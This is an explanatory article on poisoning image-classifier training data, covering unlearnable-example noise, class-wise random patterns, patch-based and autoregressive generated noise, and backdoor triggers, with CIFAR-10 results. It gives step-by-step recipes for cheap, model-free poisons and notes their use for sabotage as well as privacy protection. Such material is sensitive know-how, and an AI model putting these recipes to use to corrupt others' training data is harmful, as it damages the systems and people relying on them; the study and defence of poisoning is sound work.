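# Data Poisoning with Fixed Noise Patterns and with Rotation or Translation Triggers

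## What does it mean to poison training data without attacking a model?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the examples a machine-learning model learns from so that the model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. In the best-known methods for images, the attacker uses a neural network's responses to work out which small change to each picture will do the most damage. Other methods don't need a network. An attacker can add the same pattern of random noise to every training picture of a cat, or rotate a few photographs by a fixed angle and give them a false label. These crude changes can ruin a network's accuracy or make it learn a hidden rule.

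### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes a picture $x$ and returns a score for each possible label. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a modern network has millions. Training begins with random parameters and a set of labelled pictures $(x_i, y_i)$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ turns each prediction into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The training program calculates which small change to the parameters would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats the process over many passes through the data. It is looking for

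$$\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Any pattern in the training pictures that helps predict the labels will lower the loss, even if it is unrelated to the object shown. Developers therefore judge a network by its test accuracy, the share of pictures outside the training set that it labels correctly. Low training loss is a good guide to test accuracy only when both sets of pictures come from the same source, which is no longer true once the training set is poisoned.

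Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels. It has ten classes of 6,000 pictures each, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The usual network is ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and "skip connections" that carry a signal past some of them. Trained on clean CIFAR-10, it labels about 94 to 95% of test pictures correctly, while random guessing would get 10%. Backdoor research often also uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes.

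### Adversarial perturbations and the norm budget

An evasion attack leaves the training data alone and strikes a finished model. Its tool is the adversarial example, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines as an input whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with minimal perturbation. To find the perturbation $\delta$, the attacker holds the parameters still and adjusts the picture so as to raise the loss:

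$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The condition on the right is the norm budget. A colour picture stores three values for each pixel, each from 0 to 255, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any of these values. The budget is stated on a scale where the full range is 1, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ means that each value may move up or down by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. People generally do not notice changes this small.

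Some experiments instead limit the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with a length of about 1.74. A Euclidean limit of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, is much tighter.

The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small steps in the direction that changes the loss fastest and clips the result back inside the budget after each step.

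### Spoiling a model, or planting a rule in it

An availability attack makes a model bad at its ordinary work. In the version that matters here, the attacker changes the training pictures slightly, leaves every label correct, and does nothing at test time. The damage appears on ordinary, unaltered pictures. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write the aim as one problem nested inside another:

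$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big] \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

The condition describes an honest trainer who minimises the loss on the poisoned pictures. The maximisation describes an attacker who wants the resulting network $F$ to have the highest possible loss on clean pictures from the same source $\mathcal{D}$. No one can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, because each trial change to the noise would mean working back through an entire training run, so practical attacks use substitutes.

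This kind of poisoning has several names. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "unlearnable examples", "perturbative availability poisons", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks" along with "availability attacks".

An attacker has to poison nearly all of the training data to make a whole model fail. When Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 still reached about 87% accuracy. It reached 84.3% when trained on the clean 20% alone, so the clean images were enough and the poisoned ones added very little. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) confirms that experiments still normally poison all of the data. An attacker can also poison every image in one class and leave the other classes clean. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, did this with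 the noise of Huang and colleagues, accuracy fell to 2.4% on the poisoned class and stayed at 94.6% on the other nine.

A backdoor attack needs far less data and has a narrower aim. The attacker puts a trigger into a small share of the training pictures and usually relabels them as a chosen target class. NIST traces the method to BadNets (2017), which stamped a small patch onto some training pictures and changed their labels. The network still handles ordinary pictures well, so its test accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. At test time the attacker has to act again by putting the trigger into an input. A rotation or shift of the whole picture can also serve as the trigger.

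Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, set out the standard measures. If $T(x;\tau)$ is the picture $x$ with trigger $\tau$ applied, and the attacker has altered $|\mathcal{I}_p|$ of $N$ training pictures, then

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{I}_p|}{N}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr_x\big[f_\theta(T(x;\tau)) = y_{\text{target}}\big].$$

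A poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 means 500 altered pictures. If the test pictures include some already in the target class, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 would be close to 10% even for an accurate network that ignored the trigger. Dirty-label attacks change the labels, while clean-label attacks leave them correct.

### Noise that comes from a model

Most availability attacks compute their noise, and two methods of doing so serve as the usual points of comparison. Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimising noise, which makes the training pictures too easy:

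$$\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f'_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon.$$

Here $f'$ is a source network that the attacker trains only to make the noise, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the noise in whichever norm the budget uses. The attacker alternates between training $f'$ for a few steps on the noisy pictures and using PGD to adjust the noise so that the loss falls further, and stops once $f'$ makes almost no errors. The method is called "min-min" because both steps minimise the loss. The idea is that a later network will learn almost nothing from a picture with almost no loss, because there is almost no error to correct.

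Huang and colleagues built the noise in two forms. Sample-wise noise is a separate pattern $\delta_i$ for each training image. Class-wise noise is a single pattern $\delta_{y_i}$ shared by all images with label $y_i$, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten patterns. In their tests, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 95% to 19.93% with sample-wise noise and to 16.42% with class-wise noise.

Error-maximising noise instead increases a network's error on the training pictures. Fowl and colleagues trained a network on clean data, froze it, and used 250 steps of PGD to turn every training picture into an ordinary adversarial example for that network, keeping the correct labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on the result scored 6.25% on clean test pictures, which is worse than guessing. They argue that the noise carries features of some other class, so training on it is like training on wrong labels. To support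 this, they relabelled each poisoned picture with the class that the frozen network assigned to it, and training then worked almost as well as on clean pictures.

This result differs from that of Huang and colleagues, who had also tried sample-wise error-maximising noise and found that the network learned perfectly well despite it. They used 20 steps of PGD, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also included random alterations of the pictures in the computation. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) favours Fowl and colleagues' stronger recipe, reporting 11.21% for adversarial poisoning on the same network and dataset.

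### Noise with no model behind it

An attacker makes a non-adversarial perturbation without using a model, either by drawing it from a random-number generator or by choosing it directly. The term "non-adversarial" describes only how the perturbation is made, and the person who adds it may be as hostile as any other attacker. Noise made with even a simple model does not qualify. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, for example, uses only linear classifiers, which takes little computation, but its noise still comes from a model. A rotation through a fixed angle qualifies because it requires no model. The norm budget is of little use for describing a rotation, though, because even a slight turn can replace a dark pixel with a bright one along an edge.

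The simplest example of generated noise is the "universal random perturbation" that Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. They drew one random pattern for each CIFAR-10 class and added it to every training image in that class. With a noise budget of 8/255, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.62% to 10.12%. Producing the noise took 0.1 minutes, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for their own model-based attacks and 7,411.9 minutes (about five days) for an earlier attack that trained a separate noise-generating network.

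The word "universal" had an earlier meaning in work on evasion. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) describes a universal perturbation as a single change that can be added to any picture in a broad set to alter its predicted label. An attacker computes it from a model and uses it at test time. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) considers one perturbation per class, but notes that an attacker could not use this in practice without knowing the true class of each incoming picture. Poisoning avoids this problem because training pictures come with labels. For training noise, "universal" can mean any of the first three arrangements below. The fourth is the ordinary random noise that experimenters use as a control.

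| Arrangement | Poisoned picture | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern per class | $x_i + r_{y_i}$ | Complete, if the patterns differ |
| One random recipe per class | $x_i + \delta_i$, with $\delta_i$ drawn from $P_{y_i}$ | High, if the recipes overlap little |
| One pattern for everything | $x_i + r$ | None |
| Fresh noise for each picture, one recipe for all classes | $x_i + \delta_i$, with $\delta_i$ drawn from $P$ | None |

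Yu and colleagues give every picture its own noise, but the noise for each class clusters around a different centre. This has a practical advantage over repeating a single pattern across a class. With a repeated pattern, anyone who obtains one poisoned picture and its original can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern, then remove it from every other picture in the class.

The last column of the table follows from Bayes' rule. For a network that could see only the noise, the probability of label $y$ would be

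$$P(y\mid\delta)=\frac{P(\delta\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_k P(\delta\mid k)\,P(k)}.$$

If the noise is equally likely under every label, the terms $P(\delta\mid y)$ and $P(\delta\mid k)$ cancel and leave $P(y)$. On CIFAR-10 that is 10% for each class, the same as without seeing the noise. A network cannot lower its loss by detecting such a pattern and still has to use the picture. With one distinct pattern per class, by contrast, $P(y\mid\delta)$ is 1 for the right label and 0 for the rest. The noise alone is then enough to classify the whole training set, but it is missing from every test picture. Such a pattern is a shortcut, and explanations of the attack usually start from this idea.

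The information comes from how patterns are paired with labels. If only the cat pictures carry a pattern, its presence identifies a cat. A pattern shared by all classes may still do harm, because it makes the training pictures slightly different from the test pictures, but the network can't use it instead of the object to identify the class.

Experiments with random noise agree with the algebra. Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of random noise within the same 8/255 budget. The network could still learn when each picture had its own noise, but using one random pattern per class kept it from learning anything useful in the later stages of training. Random-noise baselines in other studies lowered accuracy only a little, from 94.56% to 90.52% in the tests of Fowl and colleagues and from 94.45% to 94.11% in those of Zhu and colleagues.

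### Who would do this, and what they can control

Technically, the attacker is whoever alters the data, and in availability attacks that is often the data's owner. Companies have collected billions of photographs from the internet to train face recognition and other systems, mostly without asking. An owner who adds the right noise to a picture before publishing it leaves it looking normal to people but nearly worthless for training. Huang and colleagues had private individuals in mind and call the person who adds the noise the "defender". Fowl and colleagues call the same party the "poisoner" and suggest that social media companies could add noise to users' pictures before displaying them, both to protect privacy and to keep a commercial advantage over scrapers.

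The same method can also be used for sabotage. Tao and colleagues write from the perspective of developers who gather training data from sources they cannot trust, and cite a survey of 28 organisations in which practitioners feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish protective noise from malicious poisoning by intent, and warn that competitors could misuse the noise.

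The owner and the saboteur work under much the same limits. They can change pictures before release but cannot control the training process, and they do not know which network the trainer will use or how. An owner also cannot revise the noise once a picture is public. Generated noise suits these conditions because it requires no guess about the trainer's network, though it does require one about the labels. A pattern for "cat" works as intended only if the trainer has a class for cats, and only if other people who publish cat pictures add the same pattern or publish few clean ones.

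Practical use has hardly begun. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective methods by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), grades each method by the maturity of its evidence. It classes eight methods as structured shortcuts, the group closest to generated noise. Five of these have no deployment evidence, and the other three have at most been tested in an application scenario such as medical imaging.

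## How can a fixed noise pattern stop a network from learning?

The simplest version of the attack needs only a random-number generator and a list of labels. For each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the attacker makes a pattern the size of a picture, randomly setting each value to +8/255 or −8/255 with equal probability. The attacker then adds that pattern to all 5,000 training pictures in the class. The labels stay correct, and the pictures look the same to a person. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, trained a ResNet-18 on pictures with this kind of noise. It scored 10.03% on clean test pictures, where random guessing would give 10%, compared with 94.37% after training on unaltered data. A coarser pattern of four coloured squares, called Regions-4, gave 10.32%.

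Other groups get nearly the same figure for one random pattern per class. Tao and colleagues report 10.12%, and Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) report 10.46% in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. The noise also works on CIFAR-100, a set of similar pictures sorted into 100 classes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw accuracy on it fall from 74.14% to 1.30%, where guessing gives 1%.

The damage comes from pairing each noise pattern with a label. The amount of noise does not explain it, because the network still learned when Huang and colleagues gave each picture its own random noise within the same limit.

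This pairing removes most of the error that would otherwise drive learning. With cross-entropy loss, if the network gives the correct label a probability $p$, the correction to that label's score is proportional to $1-p$. At the start, $p$ is about 0.1 and the correction is large. Once the network recognises the pattern well enough to reach $p = 0.99$, the correction is only about a ninetieth as large, so the network learns little more about the animal or vehicle. The test pictures don't contain the pattern, so the network has learned little that helps it classify them.

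Zhu, Yu and Gao checked that the network relies on the noise. It scored 10.46% on clean held-out pictures but 100% on held-out pictures with the patterns added. It still scored 99.84% after they had also raised every pixel value by 0.5, half the full range. A developer who sets aside part of a poisoned collection to check the model would therefore get a misleadingly perfect score.

### Why an invisible pattern is a clear signal

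A network can detect a pattern too faint for people to see. Simple arithmetic explains this, starting from the Euclidean length of a ±8/255 pattern, which is about 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

A detector could multiply each value in a picture by the matching value in the pattern, add up the products and divide by the pattern's length. If the picture contains the pattern, the pattern always adds 1.74 to the result. The rest of the picture also contributes, because its bright pixels may happen to fall on more plus signs than minus signs. Part of that contribution is the same for all pictures, so the detector can subtract it. The remainder varies from picture to picture.

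The size of this variation follows from the pixel statistics. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.247 for red, 0.243 for green and 0.262 for blue). Along a randomly chosen direction, whole pictures typically vary by about the same amount. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but the random signs of the pattern cancel the effect of this on average. If $\epsilon$ is the noise budget, $d$ the number of values and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, then

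$$\frac{\text{contribution of the pattern}}{\text{variation between pictures}}=\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\approx\frac{0.0314\times 55.4}{0.25}\approx 7.$$

On any single pixel, the noise is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, too faint to detect reliably. Over the whole picture, the pattern's 3,072 small contributions add up, while those of the picture itself mostly cancel. A detector with its threshold at 0.87, halfway between the typical values with and without the pattern, would have a margin of about 3.5 standard deviations on each side. If the variation followed a bell curve, the detector would misjudge roughly one picture in 4,000. The ten patterns also hardly interfere with one another, since one random pattern typically adds only about 0.03 to the output of another's detector.

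Zhu, Yu and Gao tried almost exactly this on real data. They built a linear classifier whose weights were the ten noise patterns, with no training, and it correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned pictures. A linear model they trained on clean CIFAR-10 correctly classified only 46.53% of its own training pictures.

They also proved a theorem about this kind of noise. For $N$ pictures in $C$ classes, a linear model can separate the poisoned classes perfectly with probability at least

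$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

The bound improves as pictures get larger or the noise gets stronger. For CIFAR-10, $d\epsilon^2$ is only about 3, so the bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing. With the same budget and number of pictures, the bound would be positive only above about 253,000 values per picture, which is a colour image of roughly 290 by 290 pixels. The evidence for small pictures therefore comes from the direct count, which is much better than the theorem guarantees.

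The strength of the signal depends on how the attacker draws the noise. Choosing between the two extremes by coin toss uses the whole budget at every pixel. Huang and colleagues instead drew each value evenly from the range between −8/255 and +8/255, which gives a typical length of about 1.0 and a ratio of 4 instead of 7. Their class-wise noise still stopped the network from learning. A defender can exploit a signal this clear by estimating the patterns with a linear model and projecting them out of the pictures.

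### Single pixels and larger blocks

ResNet-18, a convolutional network, scans a picture with small filters that each cover a few neighbouring pixels. It has to discover the noise during training, and in the meantime it can learn something about the objects. Huang and colleagues found that class-wise random noise became effective mainly after the 15th epoch, or pass through the training data. A developer who stopped training around then could avoid most of the damage.

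Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, looked for patterns that networks would learn sooner. They divided the picture into regions and gave each region a single colour, choosing +8/255 or −8/255 at random for red, green and blue. Regions-4 has four squares of 16 by 16 pixels, while a pattern with 1,024 regions has separate noise on every pixel. For each pattern, they trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and recorded its final and highest accuracy on clean test pictures.

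| Regions per pattern | Final accuracy (%) | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.79 | 75.83 |
| 2 | 31.14 | 34.96 |
| 4 | 11.45 | 24.51 |
| 16 | 20.32 | 24.54 |
| 64 | 13.00 | 33.21 |
| 128 | 12.22 | 44.26 |
| 1,024 | 11.64 | 66.58 |

Noise with four square regions and noise with 1,024 regions, one per pixel, lead to nearly the same final accuracy, but accuracy changes very differently during training. With 1,024 regions, the network at one point labels two-thirds of clean pictures correctly, then loses that ability. With four, its accuracy never exceeds 24.51%, the lowest peak among the 25 kinds of noise in the study. Several of the others were generated using a model, including class-wise error-minimising noise, with a peak of 33.22%, and adversarial noise from 250 steps of PGD, with a peak of 57.30%.

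Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the network learns the noise. For each kind of noise, they recorded the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5. When the loss fell sooner, peak test accuracy tended to be lower. This correlation across very different kinds of noise doesn't prove that speed is the cause. The explanation does fit how convolutional filters work, since a filter covering a few pixels can detect a flat tint almost anywhere inside a large square.

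A single tint for the whole picture barely works, even though flat colour is so easy to detect, partly because there are too few tints. Two choices for each of three colours give only eight combinations, so at least two of the ten classes must share one. Dividing the picture into four regions allows 4,096 combinations, which reduces the chance of any two classes sharing a pattern to about 1%. Photographs also differ greatly in overall brightness and colour, so a faint tint is much easier to confuse with ordinary lighting than a checkered pattern is.

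Whether the peak matters depends on whether the developer has clean pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that developers routinely keep the version of a model that scores best on validation data, so even one who suspects nothing would end up near the peak. But if the validation pictures come from the same poisoned source, the version that is best at classifying pictures by their noise will score highest, as the 100% validation result of Zhu, Yu and Gao suggests. Noise on individual pixels may be enough against a developer with no clean pictures, but it is a poor choice against one who has a few hundred.

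The effect also depends on the type of network. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small patches and learns how they relate to each other. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained one on clean CIFAR-10, and it reached 84.99% accuracy. Regions-4 noise reduced this to 15.00%. Class-wise noise on individual pixels reduced it only to 29.66%, compared with 10.03% for ResNet-18.

### Giving every picture its own noise

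Yu and colleagues adapted a method that Isabelle Guyon wrote in 2003 for generating artificial test data, so that each picture would get its own noise but the noise would still mark its class. For CIFAR-10, with the 8-pixel patch size they used, their version works as follows.

1. **Choose a corner for each class.** The noise begins as a 5 by 5 grid, or 25 numbers, which describe a point in 25-dimensional space. The program gives each class a different corner of a hypercube, the equivalent of a cube in that space. A hypercube with 25 dimensions has more than 33 million corners, so there are plenty to choose from.
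2. **Scatter points.** For each training picture, the program draws 25 numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each class now has a round cloud of points, one for every picture.
3. **Stretch and move the cloud.** The program multiplies the points by a random matrix, using a new matrix for each class. This stretches and tilts each cloud in its own way by making the 25 numbers depend on one another. The program then moves the cloud to the corner for its class.
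4. **Enlarge the numbers into patches.** Each number becomes a square of 8 by 8 identical pixels. The 25 squares form an image of 40 by 40 pixels, which the program crops to 32 by 32.
5. **Scale the noise down.** The program shrinks the result to a fixed Euclidean length and adds it to a picture with the same label.

In symbols, the noise for a picture with label $y$ is

$$\delta=\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon'\,\frac{P(zA_y+c_y)}{\|P(zA_y+c_y)\|_2},\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

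where $z$ is the random draw, $A_y$ the matrix for the class, $c_y$ its corner, and $P$ the enlargement and cropping. Yu and colleagues set $\epsilon'$ to 6/255, which gives a length of about 1.30, or three-quarters the length of a full ±8/255 pattern. The limit applies to the noise as a whole, so single pixels may change by more than 8/255.

If the hypercube is large compared with the clouds, a flat boundary can separate any two classes of noise. Yu and colleagues designed the noise this way after finding that the noise from four model-based attacks was almost linearly separable too. The algorithm uses only the size of the images and the number in each class, not the images themselves.

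### Why the noise needs patches

The attack fails without the enlargement step. Yu and colleagues also generated noise without this step, using one independent number for every pixel value, and left everything else the same. They trained ResNet-18 with the usual random crops and flips, and its test accuracy stayed high on all three datasets they tried.

A random crop on CIFAR-10 normally means adding a border of four pixels and cutting out a 32 by 32 window at a random position. In effect, this shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. If every pixel has its own random value, a shift of one pixel is enough to line up each value with an unrelated neighbour, and a detector tuned to the original position finds almost nothing. With patches 8 pixels wide, most pixels still land on the same value after a small shift. The share that still matches after a shift of $s$ pixels across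 and $t$ pixels down is about

$$\left(1-\frac{s}{8}\right)\left(1-\frac{t}{8}\right).$$

This is 88% for a shift of one pixel in one direction and 25% for the largest possible shift in both directions. Averaged over all 81 positions of the window, it is about 52%. A flip is less of a problem, because it only adds a mirror image for the network to learn.

This account doesn't explain why class-wise random noise, which also has an independent value at every pixel, ruined the networks of Huang and colleagues despite training with random shifts, crops, flips and rotations. The difference is probably repetition. Crops and flips turn one fixed pattern into at most 162 versions, so each version appears about 30 times per epoch in a class of 5,000 pictures. A convolutional network can learn these versions, but slowly, which would fit the high peak of 66.58% for noise on individual pixels. In Yu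 and colleagues' noise, the pictures in a class share only the corner, and the scatter around it makes each picture's noise different even before cropping.

Yu and colleagues suggest that patches help because they make nearby pixels similar, as they are in natural pictures. They compared 8-pixel patches only with no patches, so their experiment does not show how large a patch has to be or which of these explanations is right.

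### How much damage it does, and at what cost

With patches, the noise worked on every dataset and network that Yu and colleagues tried. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and the ImageNet subset contains the first 100 classes of a large collection of higher-resolution photographs. Each cell gives the percentage of clean test pictures that the network labelled correctly, first after training on clean data and then after training on poisoned data.

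| Dataset | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.4 → 18.1 | 96.2 → 8.0 | 96.4 → 7.8 | 96.7 → 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 → 28.3 | 94.7 → 13.5 | 94.8 → 14.9 | 95.0 → 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.5 → 10.9 | 74.8 → 9.0 | 75.2 → 8.4 | 76.5 → 7.6 |
| ImageNet subset | 79.1 → 10.7 | 79.7 → 11.0 | 82.4 → 10.8 | 82.9 → 14.7 |

Guessing among 100 classes gives only 1% accuracy, so a network that scores 11% on the ImageNet subset has kept some ability to recognise objects, even though the numbers in the last two rows look similar to those for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, one fixed random pattern per class does more damage. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 1.30% accuracy with such patterns, compared with 9.0% here. Varying the noise protects it against a leaked original but seems to weaken it somewhat. The varied noise still did better than the sample-wise error-minimising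 noise of Huang and colleagues, which left ResNet-18 at 14.81% on CIFAR-100.

The great advantage of generated noise is speed. On a server with one high-end graphics processor, Yu and colleagues needed about 3,500 seconds to compute error-minimising noise for CIFAR-10 and about 4,100 seconds for adversarial noise. For the ImageNet subset, the two methods took more than 28,000 and 30,000 seconds, or around eight hours each. Their own algorithm took less than 3 seconds on every dataset and did not need a graphics processor. The optimised methods are slow because they run each picture forwards and backwards through a network many times, up to 250 for adversarial noise.

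Optimised noise can also require extra data. To protect 50 people in a face-recognition dataset, Huang and colleagues first computed noise on photographs of 100 other people. Yu and colleagues needed no extra photographs. The network recognised the 50 people in only 13.6% of clean test pictures, compared with more than 80% for everyone else.

### A replication with a higher figure

Yu and colleagues say their noise is as powerful as the advanced attacks. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, it reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 13.54%, lower than any of the six rival attacks except adversarial noise, which reduced it to 6.25%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the same kind of noise on the same network and dataset in 2023 and measured an accuracy of 25.75%.

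Noise strength cannot explain the gap, since both groups set it to 6/255, but their training settings differed. Yu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters, to a tenth at epochs 50 and 75. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained for 60 epochs and lowered the rate gradually. They also used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which the other paper does not list among its settings. Chance may also have contributed, because every run of the algorithm produces new corners and matrices. Both papers give a single accuracy figure with no range over repeated runs, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

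The training recipe probably explains some of the difference, because most of the other sample-wise attacks also did worse in the replication. Accuracy rose from 19.93% to 24.56% under error-minimising noise, from 6.25% to 7.96% under adversarial noise, and from 33.29% to 40.78% under NTGA, another model-based attack. These rises of about 2 to 7 points are smaller than the 12-point rise under the generated noise. Even so, a network at 25.75% has lost nearly 70 points of accuracy, so the replication confirms that noise that takes little computation to make can ruin training. It gives less support to the claim that this noise matches the best optimised attacks. In the same tests, the much simpler Regions-4 pattern held accuracy to 10.32%.

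## What other generated patterns have the same effect?

A fixed pattern is easy to expose because every picture in the class carries it. Averaging those pictures makes the objects fade while the pattern remains. Researchers have since found other ways to mark a class without training a model. An attacker can link neighbouring pixels by a rule, recolour a single pixel, or blur each class in its own way. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for keeping data out of models, groups these with the patch noise of Yu and colleagues. None of them requires gradients, the calculations that attackers use to optimise noise against a network.

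### Noise that follows a rule

In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) wanted noise that differed from picture to picture but that a convolutional network would still learn quickly. Each value in their autoregressive noise is a weighted sum of its neighbours, using weights that are the same for all pictures in a class but differ between classes.

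For one colour of a CIFAR-10 picture, the program starts with an empty grid of 36 by 36 cells and fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers. It then slides a 3 by 3 window across the grid, from left to right and top to bottom. Eight of the nine cells in the window already hold numbers, and the program calculates the one at the bottom right:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

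Here $x_{t-1}$ is the cell to the left, $x_{t-8}$ is the one at the top left of the window, and the $\beta$s are the weights for the class. When the grid is full, the program cuts off the first four rows and columns, which include the random start. It repeats the process for the other two colours with separate weights. It then shrinks the result to a Euclidean length of 1, compared with 1.74 for a full ±8/255 pattern. Each picture gets new starting numbers, so its noise is unique.

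A smaller version, with a 2 by 2 window and three weights, is easy to work out by hand. Suppose that for cats, each new value equals the value above plus the value to the left, minus the value diagonally up and to the left. If the random first row is 2, 4, 1 and the random first column is 2, 3, 0, the rule fills in the other four cells:

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&4&1\\3&5&2\\0&2&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

The middle value is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, and the value to its right is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2. A filter that detects this rule has the same three weights, with −1 in the place of the new value. Suppose that dogs have a different rule, in which each new value is the diagonal value plus the one above, minus the one to the left. The two filters are

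$$f_{\text{cat}}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad f_{\text{dog}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

On the top-left window, the cat filter gives −2 + 4 + 3 − 5 = 0. It also gives 0 on the other three windows, and would for any starting numbers, because the rule sets one value in each window equal to the weighted sum of the others, and the filter subtracts that value from the sum. The dog filter gives −2, −2, 6 and 6 on the same noise. The class is therefore the one whose filter gives 0 on every window.

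Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network on this principle and set every parameter by hand. The first layer applies ten filters and turns negative results into zeros. The second keeps the largest result from each filter, and the third subtracts each of these from 1. In the example, "cat" would score 1 − 0 = 1 and "dog" 1 − 6 = −5. The network correctly classified all 50,000 noise patterns they generated (5,000 per class). An ordinary linear model cannot sort the noise this way.

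In a poisoned picture, the filter also responds to the photograph. The weights in each rule add up to 1, so the values in each filter add up to 0. Flat areas such as clear sky therefore cancel out too, but edges do not. The hand-set network would probably fail on poisoned photographs because it keeps only the largest response, which could come from one sharp edge. A trained network can combine responses from many parts of the picture.

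The rule holds wherever the window is, so a random crop does not disturb it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore did not need the large patches that Yu and colleagues used. The rule also holds when the noise is weaker. When they halved the noise's length to 0.5, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures rose only from 11.75% to 14.28%. With Regions-4, the pattern of four coloured squares, the same change raised accuracy from 20.75% to 57.48%. With one random pattern per class, accuracy rose from 18.45% to 93.76%, about the same as after clean training.

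### Transfer to other datasets and networks

Finding good weights is slow because many random choices make the numbers grow without limit, and others produce rules too similar to tell apart. The search for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor, but the attacker only has to do it once because the weights do not depend on the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same ten sets of weights for CIFAR-10, for the house numbers of SVHN and for STL-10, which has larger photographs and only 5,000 training pictures. For CIFAR-100 they searched for 100 new sets. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures. The noise has a length of 1, except on STL-10, where it is 3.

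| Dataset | Clean training (%) | Autoregressive noise (%) | One random pattern per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.40 | 6.77 | 9.68 |
| STL-10 | 83.65 | 11.65 | 72.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.62 | 11.75 | 18.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.30 | 4.24 | 73.90 |

The 73.90% in the last row is much higher than the 1.30% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured in 2023, also with one random pattern per class on CIFAR-100. The 2023 patterns used the full 8/255 at every pixel, which probably explains most of the difference. Fixed random noise seems to need that extra strength to work, at least on CIFAR-100.

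On CIFAR-10, six types of convolutional network scored between 9.24% and 15.17% after training on autoregressive noise. A vision transformer scored 19.66%, compared with 74.47% for fixed random noise of the same length and about 41% for both error-minimising and error-maximising noise. This surprised Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who had designed the noise for convolutions. The noise may have worked on the transformer because the model's first step takes weighted sums of the pixels in each 4 by 4 patch. Each patch contains four complete 3 by 3 windows, so this step can apply the same filters as a convolution.

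The result also depends little on the training recipe. Over nine combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, ResNet-18's accuracy averaged 12.23%, with a standard deviation of 1.22 points. With fixed random noise, it averaged 33.39% with a standard deviation of 31.24 points, so a single accuracy figure is a poor summary of that noise's effect.

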